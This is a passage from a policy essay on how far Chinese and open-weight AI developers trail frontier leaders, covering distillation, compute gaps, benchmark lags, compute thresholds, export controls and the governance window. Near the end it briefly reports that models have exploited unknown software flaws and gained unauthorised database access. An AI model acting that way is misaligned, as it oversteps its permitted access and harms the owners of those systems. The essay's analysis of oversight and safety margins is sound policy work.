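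Lambert roughly estimates from Anthropic's figures that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion Ai2 used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve a model. But using the material to improve a model is a research problem, because answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student model worse. Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to these companies' later-stage training, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a time lag.

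Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but we can't tell that from their number alone. If each ran to 25,000 tokens, they would contain 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. However, the exchanges served several purposes, so only some of them can have taught a model to reason.

### What countermeasures have done so far

Anthropic responded by using software to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightening identity checks, and exchanging information with other companies and the authorities. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. By May 2026 a congressional committee had passed a bill against distillation, and an executive order had called for action. A Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres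 abroad took effect on 19 November.

A delay at Z.ai is some evidence that the safeguards work. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, a month or two late, but the new chip rule could push it into 2027.

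This is one anonymous account of one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from other causes. The same article reports that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses all its computing power abroad, but that is evidence about compute rather than distillation.

### What a student can't get from its teacher

Distillation doesn't replace the base model. Gudibande and colleagues gained more from using a larger base model than from adding training examples. DeepSeek similarly thought that going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower therefore still has to pay for pretraining or use someone else's open-weight model.

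The student also has to do most of the work of reinforcement learning itself. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that developers use other companies' models mainly to prepare a student for reinforcement learning, especially in a field that is new to it. The student then has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute in this kind of training. Using a rival's model to grade millions of these attempts would be too expensive. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes a larger share of a model's final performance.

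Providers can withhold the reasoning, the most valuable part of an answer, as OpenAI did with o1. Google showed Gemini's reasoning at first, then stopped. Lambert thinks answers without reasoning are much harder to learn from. If hiding the reasoning cut the saving from fourfold to twofold, the follower in the earlier example would be 7 months behind instead of 4.

The best teacher isn't always the newest or strongest model, which limits what a provider can achieve by protecting its flagship. Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model often works best. The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed also suggest this. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan were still describing the use of GPT-4o as a teacher, almost two years after its release.

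A student can overtake its teacher. Some of the students Busbridge and colleagues trained reached a lower loss than their teachers, although the fitted formula doesn't allow for this because it only adds to the teacher's loss. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

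Reinforcement learning is another way for a student to surpass its teacher. If distillation raises the share of problems a student can solve from 1% to 70%, the student then gets a useful signal from most of its attempts. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models but expected that doing so would improve them substantially. However, the further a student goes beyond its teacher, the more it relies on its own compute, which a follower is short of. The leader will probably also have a better model by then.

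### What happens when the leader withholds its best model

A follower can't distil a model until it has access to it. Suppose the leader keeps a new model to itself for some months, and the follower needs three months after the release to collect answers and train on them. Under the earlier assumptions, the follower would take 10 months to match the model without distillation, and its shortage of compute would keep it at least 4 months behind even with distillation.

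| Months before the leader releases its model | Months until the follower matches it | When the public sees the follower catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 months after the release |
| 3 | 6 | 3 months after the release |
| 6 | 9 | 3 months after the release |
| 12 | 10 | 2 months before the release |

Withholding the model lengthens the lag from 4 months to at most 10, because by then the follower can match the model without distilling it. To someone comparing release dates, the follower would instead appear to catch up faster and eventually take the lead. The lag would grow by less than the table shows if the follower could get part of the saving from older models still on sale.

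The leader also loses revenue when it withholds a model. Lambert expects some companies to restrict their models to their own products, but doubts that any leading developer will stop selling direct access altogether. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access would be only a temporary setback for the Chinese laboratories that rely on it. Independent laboratories would suffer most, while large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have data from their own devices and video services.

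## Do measured gaps match the arithmetic?

Under the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute trails by about 10 months without help from the leader, or about 4 months if distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of four. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put followers three to seven months behind. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because researchers compared different kinds of models, used different rules for when a follower has caught up, and rarely knew how much compute either developer had used.

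### What researchers have measured

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the lag, most of them based on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers computer hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

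| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best models, since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
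| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Epoch AI rounded the first figure down to three months in its headline. The figure's 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise to four months by May 2026 is too small to show that the gap widened.

The Chinese lag is longer than the open-weight lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. One reason is that the Chinese comparison leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, treating two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. The Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese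 model first matched GPT-4.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

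A shortage of compute alone would not produce this difference, because a follower that goes through the same levels of ability as the leader should lag equally on short and long tasks. The longer lag on the network attack suggests that GLM-5.2's training favoured short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

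Other tests give similar figures. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus Research's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months in the length of hacking task they can complete. That length has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

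All of these comparisons except the Chinese one describe open-weight models, whose developers are not always short of compute. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet its Ergo model trails the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro by three months. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Anthropic's estimated 2.7 × 10²⁵. These lags are therefore only rough evidence of the effect of a compute deficit.

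### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by an average of 8 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the leader's score rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap should equal a lag of just under seven months, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Each ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. A follower can therefore count as caught up when it is probably still behind. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The remaining one-month difference is unsurprising, because the leader's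 score rises in jumps and 14 points a year is only an average.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows how much the measured lag depends on the rule used. It came out on 27 January 2026 and scored 148.2. The first model to pass that score was OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with 150.0, so the strict lag is 173 days. A looser rule, with a tolerance of about two points, would treat Kimi K2.5 as level with GPT-5 and the almost identical GPT-5 Pro. The count would then start on 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153, and the lag would be 70 days, more than three months shorter.

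The looser rule is useful for checking whether the tests can distinguish two models. The lag formula concerns equal capability, so the strict figure of six months is a better comparison for it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, a six-month lag means the leader has 3.9 times the follower's effective compute. To stay that close with a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower would need other advantages that multiply its effective compute by about 2.6.

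### Release dates, indexes and unreleased models

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so nobody can observe the smooth curves that the arithmetic assumes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 gives this as one reason lags are hard to estimate. A follower's lag grows by one day each day between its releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

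A follower that releases every six months and is two months behind on each release day is five months behind on average and eight months behind just before its next release. If it releases only once a year, the average rises to eight months and the peak to 14, even if each new model is still only two months behind on release day. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects its own release interval to lengthen in this way if it loses its overseas computing power.

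The choice of index can change the order of two models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, averages four benchmarks of agent work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on that average, though Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own work. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scores 5 points lower than Fable. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag also differ. Raschka puts it at 95 days when the weights came out, but on the ECI the leader had passed Kimi K3's score at least 133 days before that release.

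Even a single index changes as researchers add results and refit it. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the data Epoch AI used in May 2026, and by 10.7 points in the data from September.

Measured gaps also depend on test conditions. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour hacking tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the recent rate of improvement, that difference equals about ten months of progress, longer than any lag in the table. AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens differed. A long run on the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If AISI had given each model the same amount of money instead, the followers could have made more attempts.

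All of these lags are measured from the leader's release of a model, which may come long after training ended. Cloutier and colleagues report a delay of 218 days for GPT-4, and they estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Claude Fable 5. If the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched was also released 114 days after its training ended, the lag between the ends of training would be 178 days instead of 64, minus however long Moonshot held back its own model.

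### How much of the follower's rise can compute explain?

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some of the models it scores, which allows a more direct test. These figures come from its May 2026 data:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
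| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Epoch AI labels the compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and everything below that involves GPT-5 depends on it.

The two OpenAI models come closest to a controlled comparison, since one company released both in the same week. GPT-5 used 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored 9 points higher. Ho and colleagues' measurements suggest that a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 11 points, so the gap should have been 10 to 12. That is a good match, although OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away. Extra compute may also add fewer points at smaller scales, since gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same series,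 used a ninth of the compute of gpt-oss-120b and scored only 4 points less.

Alibaba's model fits the arithmetic much less well. It used about as much compute as gpt-oss-120b but trailed GPT-5 by only 4 points. General progress can't explain the small gap, because Alibaba's model came out two weeks before GPT-5. It did as well as the slopes would predict for a model with about five times its compute.

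Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, so it benefited from general progress in methods. GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute and, with equally good methods, should have been about 10 to 12 points ahead, but it was only 1.8 points ahead. Moonshot had therefore made up the equivalent of a seven- to eightfold difference in compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of three to six a year, they account for a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 over that period, leaving a factor of three to five unexplained.

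Distillation, Moonshot's own methods or errors in the data could explain the leftover factor. Nearly all of it would disappear if GPT-5 used a third of the estimated compute, and about half would disappear if tuning for public benchmarks raised Kimi K2.5's score by three points.

Compute explains even less of the followers' progress over time. From the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2.5, the score rose by 6 points while training compute rose by 45%. On the same slopes, the extra compute accounts for about 1.6 points, a little over a quarter of the rise. The rest is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score by a factor of four to six a year, close to the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found for leading models.

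DeepSeek's own models improved by 13 points in just over eleven months with 27% more compute. The extra compute explains about one point of that gain. Half of the gain came in less than four weeks, between DeepSeek-V3 and the first version of R1, when the company added large-scale reinforcement learning. The first gains from a new training method may take little compute, so they could also explain some of the catch-up.

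Compute doesn't explain much of the leader's rise either. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 after an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-5 scored 24 points more with about three times as much compute, but the extra compute accounts for only roughly 5 of those points. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the progress at the frontier, but they left out reasoning models, and Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast since those models appeared. More compute also doesn't guarantee a higher score. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, even though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5.

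None of this shows that compute is unimportant to the leader, because the estimates leave out the experiments in which it finds better methods.

### The follower's advantages combined

Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute for research and development, and both budgets grow fivefold a year. To match the leader's newest model six months after its release, the follower has to make up for that tenfold difference. The table gives a low and a high estimate for each advantage discussed so far.

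| Source of the gain | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the follower's own compute | 2.2 | 2.2 | Six months at fivefold a year |
| Shared algorithms and data | 1.7 | 2.4 | Six months at threefold or sixfold a year |
| Saved exploration | 1.2 | 2.3 | Share of compute spent on final runs at Z.ai or MiniMax, against 10% for the leader |
| Distillation | 2 | 4 | Without or with the teacher's written reasoning |
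| All multiplied together | 10 | 50 | |

The low estimates give almost exactly the factor of ten that the follower needs, which agrees with Epoch AI's strict lag of six months. With the high estimates, the follower would catch up in about eleven days. No measured average lag is nearly that short, so either the true values are close to the low estimates or the advantages don't multiply.

Measured gaps probably don't match the arithmetic, because distillation and saved exploration partly provide the same benefit. Suppose a published recipe for reasoning models gives a follower a twofold gain, and training on a reasoning model's answers gives a fourfold gain. If the answers already teach the follower's model everything the recipe would have helped it learn, the combined gain is fourfold, not eightfold.

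The published rates of algorithmic progress can also include distillation. MIRI's catch-up rates do, because some of the models used to estimate them had learned from stronger ones. Multiplying such a rate by a separate factor for distillation counts the same gain twice. The table uses slower rates to limit this double counting, but they can't eliminate it.

Saved exploration belongs in the calculation only if the calculation starts from the ratio of whole research budgets. The elevenfold ratio for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is between their training runs, so it already reflects any compute Moonshot moved from experiments into training. Budgets can differ by more than training runs do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

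To narrow the gap at a given date, an advantage must also help the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's essay considers three ways of catching up on this basis: inventing better methods, copying them and using the leader's models (distillation). Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent faster, since they can run fewer experiments and pay lower salaries. Leaders and followers can copy each other, and large developers may do it faster. The essay cites a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement. Only distillation clearly favours the follower, and the essay tentatively concludes that all three together probably don't make up for a tenfold deficit in compute.

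A case from biology gives some idea of how far copying alone can go. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, but did not publish the details until the following July. In those seven months, a small academic team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, from a few facts about the design. It came close to AlphaFold 2 with roughly half the compute, scoring about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

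No study has yet separated these advantages well. They all grew over the same years, so it is hard to separate them with a regression on release dates. Developers seldom disclose how much of their training data came from other models, and they may not know, because the web is full of model-written text. The controlled experiments on distillation used small models. A clean test would require training the same large model twice, once with a rival model's answers and once without, and the companies that could pay for that have little reason to publish the result.

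Informed observers disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' capability. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish homegrown capability from capability derived from the United States through means including distillation, smuggled chips and purchased training environments. They consider distillation's influence plausibly significant. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes from that model's strength that distillation contributed little to it, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and scaling.

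### Is the gap shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. In the era of reasoning models, the updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

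The trend rests on only three eras, and the researchers chose the boundaries and benchmarks afterwards. The measure also doesn't count the models that leaders released while followers were catching up. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 120 days between leading releases in the previous era. Followers needed 8.5 months to catch up on reasoning models, enough time for about two leading releases, but the 4.8 to 6 months they needed for agents was enough time for three or four.

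The lag can also shorten while the gap in capability stays the same. The leader's ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. If the lag had halved over that period, the gap in points would have stayed about the same. Epoch AI's average gap was 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, which looks more like a constant gap than a closing one.

In hacking, AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Moonshot's models are better evidence that the gap is narrowing,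 since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind six months later, so the lag can grow again when the leader finds a new method.

The main argument that the gap will widen is that followers may fall further behind in compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not grown much, and that this was probably why the capability gap had held steady. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies were building huge data centres while export controls held Chinese developers back. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had already said that the gap might be widening. Epoch AI also expects leaders to gain more than followers from using their own models for research, which could widen the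 capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

By late November the warnings were more specific. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the restrictions were delaying flagship models from developers including DeepSeek as well as Z.ai. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and blames export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the crackdown on distillation.

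A nine-month lag would be only two months longer than the average Chinese lag since 2023 and well below the maximum of 14. It also wouldn't take a large change to produce one. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a six-month lag corresponds to an effective compute ratio of 3.9 and a nine-month lag to 7.6. A follower's effective deficit would double, and its lag would grow from six months to nine, if safeguards cut the saving from distillation from fourfold to twofold or if the follower lost half of its training compute. If both happened, the lag would reach 12 months.

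A late release could produce the same headline without any loss of capability. If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 two months late, its measured lag grows by two months in the meantime. Comparing the model's lag on its release day with the release-day lags of Z.ai's earlier models would give better evidence of whether the restrictions have slowed the company's progress.

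## What do short leads mean for compute rules, export controls and safety work?

Most measured lags fall between three and seven months, and followers often catch up with less compute than the leader used. This poses a problem for laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute, and for any plan that depends on the leader having time to spare.

### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a developer has extra legal duties. Its main attraction is that a developer can calculate how many operations a model will use before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

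Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU's AI Office can also impose these duties on the developer of a smaller model by naming the model directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

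American rules use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. No federal law has replaced the order, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law, SB 53, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025). Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents. New York's final text uses the same compute and revenue tests, and Illinois also requires evaluation by outsiders. A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years,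 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Why a fixed threshold misses later models

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the EU threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released almost three years later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is below the threshold, although it scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI knew of only three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scores higher than Grok 4, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is below that threshold.

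This happens because the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, by between 3-fold and 60-fold according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU threshold will cover developers who reproduce it until the compute needed has fallen tenfold. That takes 25 months at the 3-fold rate and 7 months at the 60-fold rate. The American threshold won't cover a developer who reproduces the capability with even slightly less compute than the original.

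A regulator could keep covering the same capability by lowering the threshold as methods improve. After three years, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slow rate of improvement, or 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the fast rate. The lower figure is about 1/200 of the compute the Marin team used for its open training run, and many organisations could afford it.

The political pressure, however, is to raise the threshold. France and Germany have asked for this to spare their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026). Both sides have a point. The threshold has to rise as leaders spend more if it is to single out the few most advanced models, but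 it has to fall if it is to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability. The Act lets the Commission amend the number by itself, but no single number can serve both purposes.

Compute rules also need enough staff to enforce them. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. That is about two people for each of the eighteen or so models that Epoch AI then placed above 10²⁵ FLOP. A lower threshold would cover more models, leaving fewer staff for each.

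Some ways of improving a model add very little to its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. The Commission's guidelines generally presume that a modified model is a new one, with a new responsible developer, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75% of the pretraining compute of V3, the model it started from. Yet the step from V3 to R1, which relied on the same method, added six or seven points on Epoch AI's index. Had another company made the same modification, its compute use would have been far below the one-third threshold, though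 the Commission can still judge such cases individually.

Developers can also improve results by letting a model reason for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published benchmark results to examine how much that weakens the thresholds. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,000. Models trained with a tenth of the compute therefore needed 14 times as many tokens. (The paper gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts don't support that.) Scores also stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, so longer reasoning can make up for only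 part of a training deficit.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful, but is referring to much lower thresholds than today's. They come from MIRI's proposal for an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, including those for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and monitor those above 10²². A limit that low could restrict followers, but it would also stop most of the field.

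Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests applying the rules to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. A company then can't avoid the rules by making its next model more efficient. This works well for overseeing leaders, whose unreleased models and internal practices matter as much as any single product. A spending threshold doesn't help with followers that spend little.

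### Export controls as a delay

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. If the controls cut a rival's compute to a tenth of what it would have been, the formula for the time lag gives the delay in months, which depends on how fast the rival's effective compute grows afterwards. In the table, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year without controls, with fivefold growth from more compute multiplied by threefold growth from better methods.

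| Growth of the rival's effective compute after the cut | Delay in reaching the level it had been about to reach | Delay in reaching the level it would have reached two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold a year (compute still grows fivefold) | 10 months | 10 months |
| 7.5-fold a year (compute grows 2.5-fold) | 14 months | 22 months |
| 3-fold a year (compute stops growing) | 25 months | 60 months |

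A one-off cut in compute delays the rival by a fixed ten months. If controls also slow the growth of its compute, the delay gets longer every year, so how well a government maintains the controls matters more than how severe they are at the start.

The delays shrink if the rival can learn from the leader. If distillation cuts the compute the rival needs by a factor of four, the ten months in the top row become four.

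Gundlach and colleagues doubt that limits on compute can keep advanced capabilities from spreading to everyone. Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls only delay a rival where performance has a ceiling, as long as the rival's hardware and methods keep improving exponentially. Controls can sustain a lasting gap on measures with no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete.

A delay also matters more when countries are competing. A country that gets today's best hacking model in ten months will be using it against defenders who have had ten more months of progress. If it has a tenth of its rival's chips, then even with an equally good model it can run only a tenth as many copies at once, or test a tenth as many ideas with them.

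There is therefore a strong case for export controls as a way to stay ahead of a particular rival, but a weak one for using them to deny that rival a fixed capability permanently. Controls can only delay a capability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the delay helps only to the extent that people use the extra time well.

### The governance window

Gundlach and colleagues call the time when large developers are far ahead of widely available models a "governance window". Regulators then have only a few companies to watch, and those companies can gain experience with powerful models and work out safety procedures before such models are widely available. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a similar "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread.

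The window closes in stages as the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. On the assumptions behind the $1,000 example, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together cut that cost 3.92-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. A capability that first took $100 million of compute would cost $10 million after 20 months and $1 million after 40. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year instead, each tenfold drop would take about six months. These figures assume that nobody publishes the parameters of a model with the capability. Heim and Pilz point out that such a release spreads the capability widely and can't be undone. The lag of open-weight models is therefore often the better guide to how long the window stays open.

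The leader will usually find a dangerous new capability before anyone else, so it can test for it, warn the government and estimate roughly how much compute others would need to reach it. It can then use its own model for defence. According to CSIS, in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Defenders with access to such a model can repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. If open-weight models follow four to seven months later, as AISI found for hacking tasks, defenders have that long to make the repairs.

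*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should carry out SB 53, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. Software is relatively easy to defend, because one repair can protect everybody who installs it. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a much better model would not be enough to build a defence in time. They want governments to look for such dangerous capabilities early and be ready to restrict access to compute, which might substantially delay their spread.

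Each new capability starts another period in which only the leader has it. By the time a follower reaches the first dangerous level of capability, the leader may have reached a more dangerous one, so the largest developers need close oversight even after their earlier discoveries have spread.

The same window concentrates power. While only a few companies have a capability, they decide who may use it and on what terms. Fogelson and colleagues observe that these companies could forbid uses that only hurt their own business, as well as harmful ones. Gundlach and colleagues call the window a double-edged sword for this reason. They also raise the possibility that faster investment could improve safety if a careful organisation used it to get further ahead and gain more time. This would work only if someone knew in advance which organisation was careful, and if rivals did not respond by investing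 more. If they did, the dangerous capability would arrive sooner without a longer lead.

Whether a long window is desirable depends partly on which risks one worries about. If a single powerful system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds to the risk. Fogelson and colleagues note that if many well-behaved systems can contain a few bad ones, wide access may reduce the risk, and a long window mainly benefits whoever is ahead.

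### What a four-month lead can pay for

If a leader's closest follower needs four months to match its newest model, the leader could spend three months studying that model instead of training more capable ones. The follower would carry on in the meantime, so the leader would resume with a lead of one month.

That is the good outcome, and it requires the leader to have kept both its model and its method to itself. At 15-fold growth a year, a four-month lead amounts to 2.5 times the follower's effective compute, which other kinds of help can easily cancel:

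- If the leader released the model on the day the pause began, and the follower needs three months to collect its answers and train on them, the follower can draw level just as the pause ends.
- If the leader published a method that doubles what the follower gets from its compute, the lead drops from four months to less than one. After the pause, the leader is two months behind.

Instead of pausing, a leader could use its lead to move some of its training compute permanently to safety work. Because progress depends on the logarithm of compute, moving a quarter would mean a one-time loss of about 1.3 months. Moving half would lose about three months, the same as the pause, but the safety researchers would keep the compute for good. This assumes that the leader keeps finding better methods at the same speed. If the diverted compute also came out of its experiments, the loss would grow over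 time.

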